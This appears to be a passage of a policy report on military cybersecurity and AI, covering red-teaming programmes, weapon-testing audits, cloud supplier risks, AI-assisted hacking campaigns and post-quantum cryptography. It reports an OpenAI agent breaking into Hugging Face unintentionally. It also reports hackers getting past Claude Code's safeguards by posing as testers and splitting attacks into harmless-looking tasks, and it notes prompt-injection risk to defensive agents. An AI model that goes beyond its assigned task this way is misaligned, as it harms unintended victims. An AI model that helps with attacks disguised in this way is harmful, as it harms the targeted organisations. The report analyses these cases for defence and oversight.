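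Later research using APRICOT shows how much a defence's results depend on the test. *PAD* (2024) describes a defence that looks for a patch in an image and covers it. On APRICOT, it cut the attack's success rate to 2.27 per cent. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on high-resolution driving images, where the defence often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, and the attack worked about as well as before, or even better. PAD also mistook buildings for patches.

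Other defences did better in a trial with printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 540 frames from a phone camera and found that defences which worked on digital images generally worked on printed patches too. The exception was PAD, which sometimes flagged people as patches. These results are encouraging for a camera at close range, but they don't show how well the defences would work on a drone over a battlefield or against an enemy who had studied them.

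DARPA introduced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) in March 2025. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that attacks systems with their owners' permission, for military AI. The team would first test driverless ground vehicles in a series of exercises over nine months, then repeat the work with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings, so the red team has to test the whole system.

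DARPA's *SABER* describes attacks on AI as "theoretical" because nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and concludes that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Critics of alarming laboratory results can fairly point to this, but the systems' makers also have no field evidence that their products are safe.

The work continues. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that DARPA had given BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA has not published any results from the exercises.

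Suitable testers are hard to find. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led red teams for AI companies, ordinary red teams know how to break into networks but usually lack expertise in attacking models. Machine-learning specialists have that expertise but may not know how a state's hackers operate. The paper proposes combining the two groups, but acknowledges that it is unclear how even a combined team could test for poisoned pretraining data.

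## Why rules, audits and contracts leave military systems open

Testers can report flaws, but others have to fix them. US auditors have documented how often flaws went unfixed in weapons that are much easier to check than an AI model.

### What testers found in American weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) was the audit office's first study of how well new weapons would withstand hackers. The auditors read the results of tests that military teams had run between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes. The findings are out of date, since both the weapons and the rules have changed, but few public accounts of such tests are as detailed.

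Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing (trials in realistic conditions) in those years had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. A test team of two got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One team could watch the operators' screens in real time, and another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Another team copied 100 gigabytes of data, equivalent to a thousand AI models of 100 megabytes each, a size that might run on a drone.

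The testers seldom needed anything sophisticated. They looked up default passwords on the internet and used free software. Sometimes just scanning a system shut parts of it down. One official told GAO that breaking a password in nine seconds meant little, because an enemy with months to spare wouldn't care whether it took hours or days. The official is right about speed, but an amateur could also break a password that takes only nine seconds.

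Operators often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system the intrusion alarm worked but was always red. Its operators had stopped paying attention to it, much as Axelsson had predicted in 1999.

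Some programmes had known about their flaws for years. Testers had reported 20 vulnerabilities in one system, but when a team returned, only one had been fixed. The team used the others to take control of the system again. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on contractor error. In another test, a team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

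Many officials still told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received design information that an enemy would not have. The test organisations and the NSA rejected this, because testers received the information to make up for having less time and money than a real enemy would. The officials' objection is also weakened by the fact that testers often needed only default passwords and free software to succeed.

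The study is limited because GAO did not name the weapons and programmes could still fix flaws before the weapons entered service. One system did keep out remote attackers, but not people with physical access to it.

### What the test office has found since

The Pentagon's independent test office is called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In 2014 it tested more than 40 systems and found weak passwords and out-of-date software that earlier checks could have caught, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more encouraging. The office judged six of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Four of the others failed and two passed only in part, mainly because they were vulnerable to hacking.

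The improvement from 30 to 50 per cent could be luck. If each of the 12 systems still had a 30 per cent chance of passing, six or more would pass about one time in eight. The systems also differ from year to year, and survivability covers missiles and jamming as well as hacking.

DOT&E also reported that red teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. It said much the same in its report for 2018, but judged then that enemies were improving at least as fast as the defences. Better defences may not fully explain the red teams' difficulties, since DOT&E says the teams need more resources. Teams that tested physical security on nine missions found weaknesses at several sites that would have let an intruder go on to hack the networks.

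The tests still leave a lot out. DOT&E rated testing as adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Common problems included networks that testers were not allowed to attack and systems that reached troops before any operational test. Commanders also remained wary of realistic attacks during exercises because a successful one might disrupt the training. The office was still working on methods and tools for testing AI systems.

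### How a system can pass its checks and stay open

Much of military security consists of controls, which are required safeguards such as firewalls, encryption and limits on what each user can see. An official can check from documents that a control exists, but not that it works. One system in GAO's study limited each user's access, as the rules required, but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Officials at one defence agency gave GAO a list of controls as proof that their systems were secure, but had no test results.

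The Pentagon accepts some of this criticism. In September 2025 it announced a new approach to managing cyber risk, and said the old one had relied too heavily on static checklists and manual work. The new approach calls for continuous monitoring, which should catch more problems if someone reviews the results.

Many weapons also got their security late. GAO warned in 1996 that cyberattacks were a danger to weapons, but the Pentagon did not tell designers to plan for them in its main policy on requirements until 2015. Before about 2014, some programme offices tried to avoid security tests by arguing that nobody had given them security requirements, so there was nothing to test against. Adding protection to a finished weapon is difficult and expensive, and a well-protected new system may still have to connect to an old one.

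Security could be even harder to add late to an AI model than to ordinary software. Engineers can put a login check in front of a finished program. But if a model's developers did not record where each training image came from, they cannot later find and remove the images from a supplier they no longer trust. They may have to collect the data again and train a new model.

Testers also have much less time than enemies. Most tests in GAO's study lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Suppose a system has 30 flaws, and a search of the whole system takes an average of 200 hours to find any particular one. In 41 hours, testers would find about six. An enemy who searched for 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, would probably find all 30. If the programme fixed the six flaws that the testers reported, 24 would remain. So a short test that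 finds nothing is weak evidence of security, and one that finds six flaws suggests that there are more.

### Secrecy and short postings

The Pentagon usually classifies flaws in weapons already in service as top secret or higher, according to GAO. This hides them from enemies, but also from people who could use the information. Officials who assessed vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's weapons could not tell other programmes about specific flaws, so designers could unknowingly repeat a mistake. The staff of one heavily connected weapon did not know how weak the systems around it were. Some defenders lacked the clearance to read about threats to their own systems, and some Navy ships had nowhere to store the documents.

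The public can now see less as well, because DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports on July 30, 2026. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" for security, according to the advocacy group POGO. POGO believes the removal breaks the law and has posted its own copies. *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI* gives another official reason, which is that automated tools can combine scattered public facts into detailed profiles of a weapon's weaknesses.

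That worry is reasonable, because a model can read thousands of pages that no analyst would have time for. But the files themselves were still on the Pentagon's website in mid-August, and foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy them. Removing the links inconveniences journalists, voters and engineers at other companies more than it does those services. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), two Democratic lawmakers argue that telling the public whether weapons are safe and effective is one of the office's most important functions.

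Short postings make it easier for managers to leave flaws to their successors. GAO reported in 2008 that managers of newer weapons programmes had stayed for an average of about 17 months, less than half as long as Pentagon policy required. Managers who spend money on security in the first year may be blamed for delivering late, and if they postpone the work, they may have moved on before a tester or an enemy finds the flaw. Civilian experts leave too. Test officials told GAO that their staff tended to go to private companies once they had gained experience.

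### Who pays when security fails

The company that could prevent a breach often loses much less from it than the armed force does. Ross Anderson, a British computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that this kind of mismatch explains many security failures at least as well as technical difficulty does.

Suppose a flaw has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a breach that would cost an armed force $200 million and the supplier $10 million. Fixing it costs $5 million. The fix is worth $20 million on average to the armed force but only $1 million to the supplier, which will probably leave the flaw unfixed unless the contract requires the fix.

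Weapons contracts often left out cybersecurity requirements. In a 2021 follow-up study, GAO found that three of the five weapons programmes it reviewed had awarded contracts with none. Some programmes added vague requirements later. A contractor can then charge extra for security work because the original price did not include it.

Even a clear requirement needs checking. For years, most defence contractors scored their own compliance with the Pentagon's security rules. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in 2021, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was minus 142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP corrected its score only in 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing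 in a scheme requiring many contractors to get an outside assessment.

Such penalties give companies a reason to report honestly, but they punish false statements more reliably than poor security. A company that truthfully reports weak defences, or follows every rule and still has a serious flaw, is much less likely to be penalised.

### The Army's new command network

Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's project to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data and software, including AI tools. In July 2025 the Army gave the weapons company Anduril a contract worth about $100 million to build a prototype for one division. Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms joined Anduril's team.

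On September 5, 2025, the Army's chief technology officer rated the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo, which Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on four weeks later. His main criticism was that "we cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, regardless of clearance. The system did not log what users did, so the Army might never learn that someone had misused secret material. An enemy might also gain lasting access undetected.

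The Army had not checked the security of some outside companies' applications before they went onto the platform. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed.

Anduril replied the memo was an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for finding and fixing weaknesses, and the Army said it had dealt with the critical ones within weeks.

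These replies are compatible with the memo. Prototypes are built partly to reveal such problems, and an official who writes them down and gets them fixed is doing the job properly. It is still worrying that the basic problems resembled those in GAO's study seven years earlier. Logs and access limits are long-established safeguards, and a system that combines a whole division's data needs them more than most.

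The case also shows how responsibility can become unclear when several contractors work on one system. Palantir could truthfully say that its platform had passed, while the complete system was still unsafe. The Army needed someone to be responsible for the whole system. Publicity may have put more pressure on the companies than the contract did, since Palantir's shares fell by more than 7 per cent on the day Reuters reported on the memo.

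### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The work covered sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. The rules allowed only US citizens and permanent residents to access such data, so Microsoft paired the foreign engineers with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances.

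The arrangement worked roughly like this:

1. An engineer in China took on a technical problem and asked for an escort.
2. The engineer explained the job and sent the commands that would fix it.
3. The escort, who had access to the Pentagon's cloud, entered the commands.

Escorts were supposed to stop anything harmful, but many knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Officially, only a cleared American touched the system, but the person who understood the commands was in a country whose laws can compel people to help its intelligence services.

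Microsoft said its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it had told the US government about the arrangement. ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft had given the Pentagon in early 2025 mentioned escorted access but not that the engineers were in China. Several officials who should have known about the practice had never heard of it. ProPublica did not report any case of an engineer misusing the access, though an untrained escort might not have noticed skilful misuse.

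Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit at Microsoft's expense and began a separate investigation. The Pentagon then changed its rules for cloud suppliers, and in December Congress barred people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from working on the Pentagon's cloud systems.

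These measures close one route, but a supplier could still pair an unskilled supervisor with an expert in some other country, or with an American whom a foreign service has recruited. Proper supervision would require someone who understands the commands, and people with that skill expect much higher pay. An AI agent that maintains a military network would raise the same problem, because a person who approves its commands without understanding them adds little protection.

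### Decades of delayed maintenance

Stanton, the Pentagon's cyber defence commander, blames three decades of delayed maintenance on how the military thinks about its networks. As DefenseScoop reported in September 2026, he said that everyone in the armed forces understands the readiness of a tank, an aircraft or a ship, but that they had not treated the network as a weapon. A commander has to explain why tanks cannot move, but usually doesn't have to explain why servers run old software as long as they keep working.

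Stanton's answer was "no more". He wants units to install patches and upgrades when they come out, use standard equipment, and train on it as infantry train with their weapons. He also said that the number of zero-days had grown tenfold.

Weapons are harder to patch than office computers. Officials from one programme told GAO that they had 21 days to install each patch, but that fully testing one could take months. A bad patch is more dangerous in an aircraft than in an email system because it could kill people. Some weapons can get new software only when they return to a particular base.

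The longer a programme takes to install patches, the more known flaws a weapon has at any time. If software makers patch one serious flaw a month in the weapon's software, and the programme installs each patch after 21 days, the weapon has an average of 0.7 known, unpatched flaws. If testing delays each patch by six months, the average is six. If the number of flaws patched each month then rose tenfold, as Stanton says of zero-days, the average would be 60. The programme would have to test patches much faster, or make sure that a flaw in one part of the weapon does not expose the rest.

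The Pentagon is now trying to secure older hardware in its weapons and in the machinery that runs its bases and ships, according to *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026). But *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported a shortage of 24,000 people in its cyber workforce of about 240,000.

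### A few suppliers for everything

Large cloud companies can usually patch faster than a military base can, and they employ better security engineers, so moving a neglected system to their clouds may make it safer. But DOT&E warns that the military's growing reliance on clouds has also concentrated the risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. The Cloud One breach showed the danger of that concentration.

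The clearest public example of the danger is a 2023 theft from Microsoft. Chinese hackers obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm users' identities, and used it to forge access to email accounts at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. A US government review board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called its security culture inadequate. The State Department discovered the theft because it had paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs, which customers on cheaper plans did not have. Microsoft later gave the logs to more customers at no extra cost.

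An accident can spread in the same way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The airline Delta put its losses at $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million.

Suppose a military can use either one supplier or several. Each supplier has a 5 per cent chance a year of a serious breach, holds a copy of the same data and could do the whole job alone.

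| Arrangement | Chance that an enemy can steal the data | Chance that an enemy can stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Three unrelated suppliers | 14 per cent | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Three suppliers that share a component with its own 2 per cent chance of a breach | 16 per cent | 2 per cent |

So an armed force might want several suppliers for a service that must never stop, and only one for its most secret data. The last row is probably closest to reality, because cloud and AI companies use much of the same open-source software and many of the same chips. AI models can also share weaknesses, so switching models in a crisis may help less than the second row suggests.

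Dependence also weakens the buyer's bargaining position. Microsoft got one of the May 2026 agreements for classified networks despite the stolen key and the digital escorts. The Pentagon may have had good reasons to include it, since excluding it would have meant depending more on the other three large cloud companies. But a supplier that knows its customer can't easily leave has less reason to spend money on security.

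### Does speed conflict with security?

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and accepted "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly. The argument has some force. An enemy with better software may win before any hidden flaw matters, and troops who wait years for a secure system keep using an old, unpatched one. Frequent updates also make an intruder's access less reliable.

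Hegseth applied similar reasoning in May 2025 when he ordered the test office to cut functions that were redundant or not required by law. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows what happened to the test office's civilian posts.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in the cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |

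The cyber programme has recovered most of its posts, but the office as a whole has about half the posts it had before. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO found several causes for the drop. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO concluded that the staff cuts limit "the depth and breadth of oversight".

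Fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying weapons, get especially little attention. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to watch more of them. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Critics in Congress called the cuts "costly and reckless" in a letter to Hegseth that August, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

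Neither side has shown how many serious flaws the missing oversight would have caught. The test office supports faster delivery and wants to test earlier in development, when flaws are cheaper to fix. Earlier testing would improve both speed and security, but it requires more people working alongside the developers, and the office now has fewer testers.

Speed conflicts with security most directly when the military replaces a model before anyone has finished testing it. If a proper test takes six months and a new model arrives every three, each model is out of use before its results are ready. In 30 days, a team can run a fixed list of known attacks against a new model, but Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that passing such a list proves little. The Pentagon could reasonably accept that risk for an assistant that drafts routine letters. For a system that helps choose targets, it could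 keep using the older, tested model until testers have properly attacked the new one.

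## How AI agents change attack and defence

Attackers and defenders are both short of skilled people, but AI agents can now do much of their work. Agents may let a state unit run more operations with the staff it has, or let a small group attempt what once took a large team. Defenders use agents too, mainly to find flaws before an enemy does.

### The campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, the targets included technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into several of them.

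The hackers pretended to be security testers and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. The AI studied networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or copying data out. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

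The AI also made mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. But that model is now more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it measured the work. If it counted actions, the few that people carried out may have been the hardest. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic published too little technical evidence for them to check its account.

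Even if the figure is right, a unit's output would rise by less than it suggests, because a unit also needs analysts, linguists and lawyers. If hacking is only half of the work and agents do 85 per cent of that half, the same staff could run about 1.7 times as many operations (1 ÷ 0.575), compared with nearly seven times as many if agents did 85 per cent of everything (1 ÷ 0.15). The main shortage would then be of people to choose targets and interpret what the hackers steal, rather than of hackers.

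Agents may also ease that shortage. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

### Attacks that run unattended

A year after Anthropic's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described what Google believes is the first attack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without a person. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system watched for patches to widely used software, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, then wrote an exploit and used it. The code contained comments in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state.

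Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Such sites are usually much easier to break into than a classified network, so the case is good evidence that agents can complete an intrusion but weak evidence that they can complete a difficult one.

In a finding closer to military work, Google reported that hackers used freely available attack frameworks, which let AI agents operate hacking tools, to target an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. DiMolfetta calls the aerospace case an intrusion, which suggests that the hackers got in. Otto names no culprit and mentions no stolen files, so calling this a theft of military secrets would be premature. Google also found a group linked to China building its own automated framework, probably for espionage.

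These agents are fast but leave obvious traces. An agent could work as slowly as the Russian hackers inside FireEye did, but it would lose much of its speed advantage. Maschmeyer's trilemma predicts this trade-off.

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. August's count was nearly three times the 2025 average, well short of the tenfold growth that Lieutenant General Stanton described, although he may have been counting something else. Attackers' use of AI also produces a lot of useless output. After the makers of PHP, a language used on many websites, patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

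An agent can also attack a target that nobody intended. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the public collection of AI models. A military agent that did the same could damage a neutral country's systems, as NotPetya did, and the victim might not believe the attack was an accident.

### Could agents make hacking decisive in war?

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that AI agents could make hacking more effective between well-matched enemies. They accept that it has seldom had much effect in such conflicts, but attribute this to the limits of human staff. Analysts can study only so many targets, operators can write only so many exploits, and a team that has used up its tools needs time to replace them. They argue that an attacker using agents could keep causing damage faster than the victim repairs it.

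One proposal is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose an attacker disables ten systems a day and the victim restores five. After ten days, 50 systems are out of action, even though each one would have been easy to repair. If the victim can restore ten a day, the damage never builds up.

This is a useful way to think about a long campaign, but an attacker would need access to ten new systems every day, and the victim learns more from each attack about how to block the next. Agents may shorten preparation without removing the need to stay hidden or to learn how an unfamiliar weapon behaves. Two of the paper's five contributors also work for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI agents for hacking, so they have a stake in the subject being seen as important. No public case yet comes close to the sustained damage the paper describes.

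### Weaknesses in encryption

Most secure communication depends on public-key cryptography. It lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear, and it lets a sender sign a message so that the receiver can check who sent it. Both uses rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but would take far too long to recover them from the product.

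A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that today's common public-key cryptography relies on. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, therefore published post-quantum standards based on different problems. The move to these standards had already begun when AI gave governments another reason to hurry.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of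 several years later.

They had told the US government first. On December 2 the NSA and two other agencies said that recent discoveries affected some cryptography in use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

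Anthropic caused some confusion by publishing other papers on November 30 about the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to those papers. The NCSC and the two companies have since said the discoveries are separate. The papers describe no practical attack, but Anthropic said their results left it somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in both standards.

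*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. The companies' announcement came after the experts spoke but is compatible with their view, because a real weakness can still be impractical to exploit. For example, if a discovery cut an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, the attack would be about 268 million times easier, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. Outsiders cannot tell how large the real reduction is or how much further AI will increase it.

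### Military links and stored secrets

The NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. None of those methods is approved for national security systems, so a classified network that follows the rules should not be using them. But military work also depends on contractors, ports and telephone companies, whose commercial systems may well use them.

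The danger to stored secrets begins before anybody can break the encryption. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted material in order to read it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this problem:

> There is a problem if x + y > z.

Information is at risk if the time it must stay secret (x) plus the time needed to move to new encryption (y) is longer than the time until an enemy can break the old encryption (z). Suppose a missile's design must stay secret for 20 years, the move takes five and the enemy needs ten. Then x plus y is 25 years, well over ten, so the design is at risk. An enemy who copies the encrypted file today can read it halfway through the 20 years, and better encryption next year will not protect that copy. An order to move a unit tonight needs to stay secret only for hours, so it is safe if the new encryption is in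 place before the enemy can break the old.

Military AI involves both short-lived and long-lived secrets. The route of a single drone soon stops mattering, but a collection of labelled radar images may stay useful for many years. A model's weights may also stay useful that long if the owner keeps building new versions from the same data.

An enemy with a forged digital signature could pass off altered software as genuine, though collecting old signatures would gain them nothing. The owner of a military model can check its weights against a digital fingerprint, and usually relies on a signature to confirm that the fingerprint came from the right person. If an enemy could forge that signature, a drone might accept a corrupted model as an official update. Because the companies named no algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether their findings bring such forgery any closer.

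Some equipment will be hard to fix. Devices often use a built-in key to check their own software, and *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that such parts may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. An armed force would then have to replace the hardware. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, but a radio or missile bought last year may stay in service for decades.

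The new methods also add more data to each message. A common military digital signature is 96 bytes long, and its post-quantum replacement is 4,627. Over a slow radio link of 2,400 bits a second, sending the new signature alone would take about 15 seconds instead of a third of a second. Engineers can sign fewer messages or use secret keys that technicians load into both radios beforehand, but either change needs testing.

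The deadlines leave time for this work but may be too late. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order gave agencies until 2035 to finish, but only until 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures on their most important systems. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole move. The order predates the December warnings, and NIST now wants cryptographers to re-examine their projections because AI is advancing quickly. Owners also need equipment that can switch algorithms again, in case the new standards also prove weak.

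### Agents that work for defenders

The best public test of AI as a defender is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and the seven systems in the final analysed 54 million lines of code.

Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 per cent, up from 37 per cent at the semi-final a year earlier. They patched 43 of them and also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. An average task cost about $152, far less than a skilled person would charge for the same work.

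These results combine seven systems, so a buyer who used only one would have found fewer flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones a professional hacking unit keeps secret. But the models in the competition are now old, and today's would probably do better.

The US Army is trying agents on its own networks. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people, and has since planned an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the task force trains the agents, runs them in a sandbox (an isolated test network) and then gradually lets them work on the Army's real network. People check and retrain an agent before giving it the next task. The Army also received more than 100 proposals for Project Griffin, a larger set of defensive agents, and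 narrowed them to two companies.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none of its agents had so far strayed, and that it would loosen the limits on them over time. He gave no figures for how many intruders they had caught or missed. An agent that guards a network has to read files and logs that an intruder may have written, which lets the intruder try prompt injection. Narrow access rights reduce the damage, but Eubank's plan to loosen the limits would gradually weaken that protection.

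NATO uses AI to search its own systems for weaknesses. This work uses up to 300 billion tokens a month, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the AI-flagged issues they had assessed (Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). In November, NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with help from OpenAI, according to Tucker (2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*) report that the alliance's spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold.

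That is far better than the network alarms in the earlier example, where only one in a thousand was real. The main reason is probably that a suspected flaw is easier to check. A tester can run the program and see whether it fails, but it is often impossible to tell whether a midnight login came from an engineer or a spy. However, the 95 per cent applies only to issues that somebody has assessed, and confirmed flaws still have to be fixed.

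### How more investment shifts the balance

The offence-defence balance is military theorists' term for the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe concluded that when both sides invest more in some kinds of conflict, this first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use an invasion as one example. When both armies are tiny, most of the border is empty, so modest growth on both sides helps the attacker, who can send troops through more gaps. Once the defenders have enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. If both sides search a little more, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed, but if both search very thoroughly, few are left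 for the attacker to use.

A simplified version of the argument also takes account of slow patching. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side has the same chance, q, of finding any one of them. The two sides search independently, and the owner patches a share, p, of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The attacker then has, on average:

> E = Nq(1 − pq) usable flaws.

The attacker finds Nq flaws, and the owner has already patched a share pq of those. The table gives the result for a program with 100 flaws.

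| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Owner patches everything it finds | Owner patches 90 per cent | Owner patches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 11 | 50 |

If the owner patches everything, better searching hurts at first and then helps a great deal, in line with Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. In this model, the owner eventually benefits only by patching more than half (p > 1/2), because E peaks at q = 1/(2p).

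In practice, developers keep adding new code, which brings new flaws. Attackers and defenders may also use similar models that find the same flaws, which helps an owner who searches first and patches quickly. A maker can also search a program for flaws before releasing it, when they take little work to fix and no attacker has a copy.

### Which side gains most

Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the balance depends on what two particular opponents want, what they have to spend and how well they manage complicated systems, not on technology alone. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost its makers much more than defending against it cost Iran. She also argued that attackers often succeed because organisations run their defences badly. AI agents do not change that, because a badly run organisation can ignore an agent's warnings as easily as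 a human tester's.

AI helps weaker attackers most when their targets are badly maintained. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, a number that would previously have suggested a team. Google has since warned that AI gives attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit.

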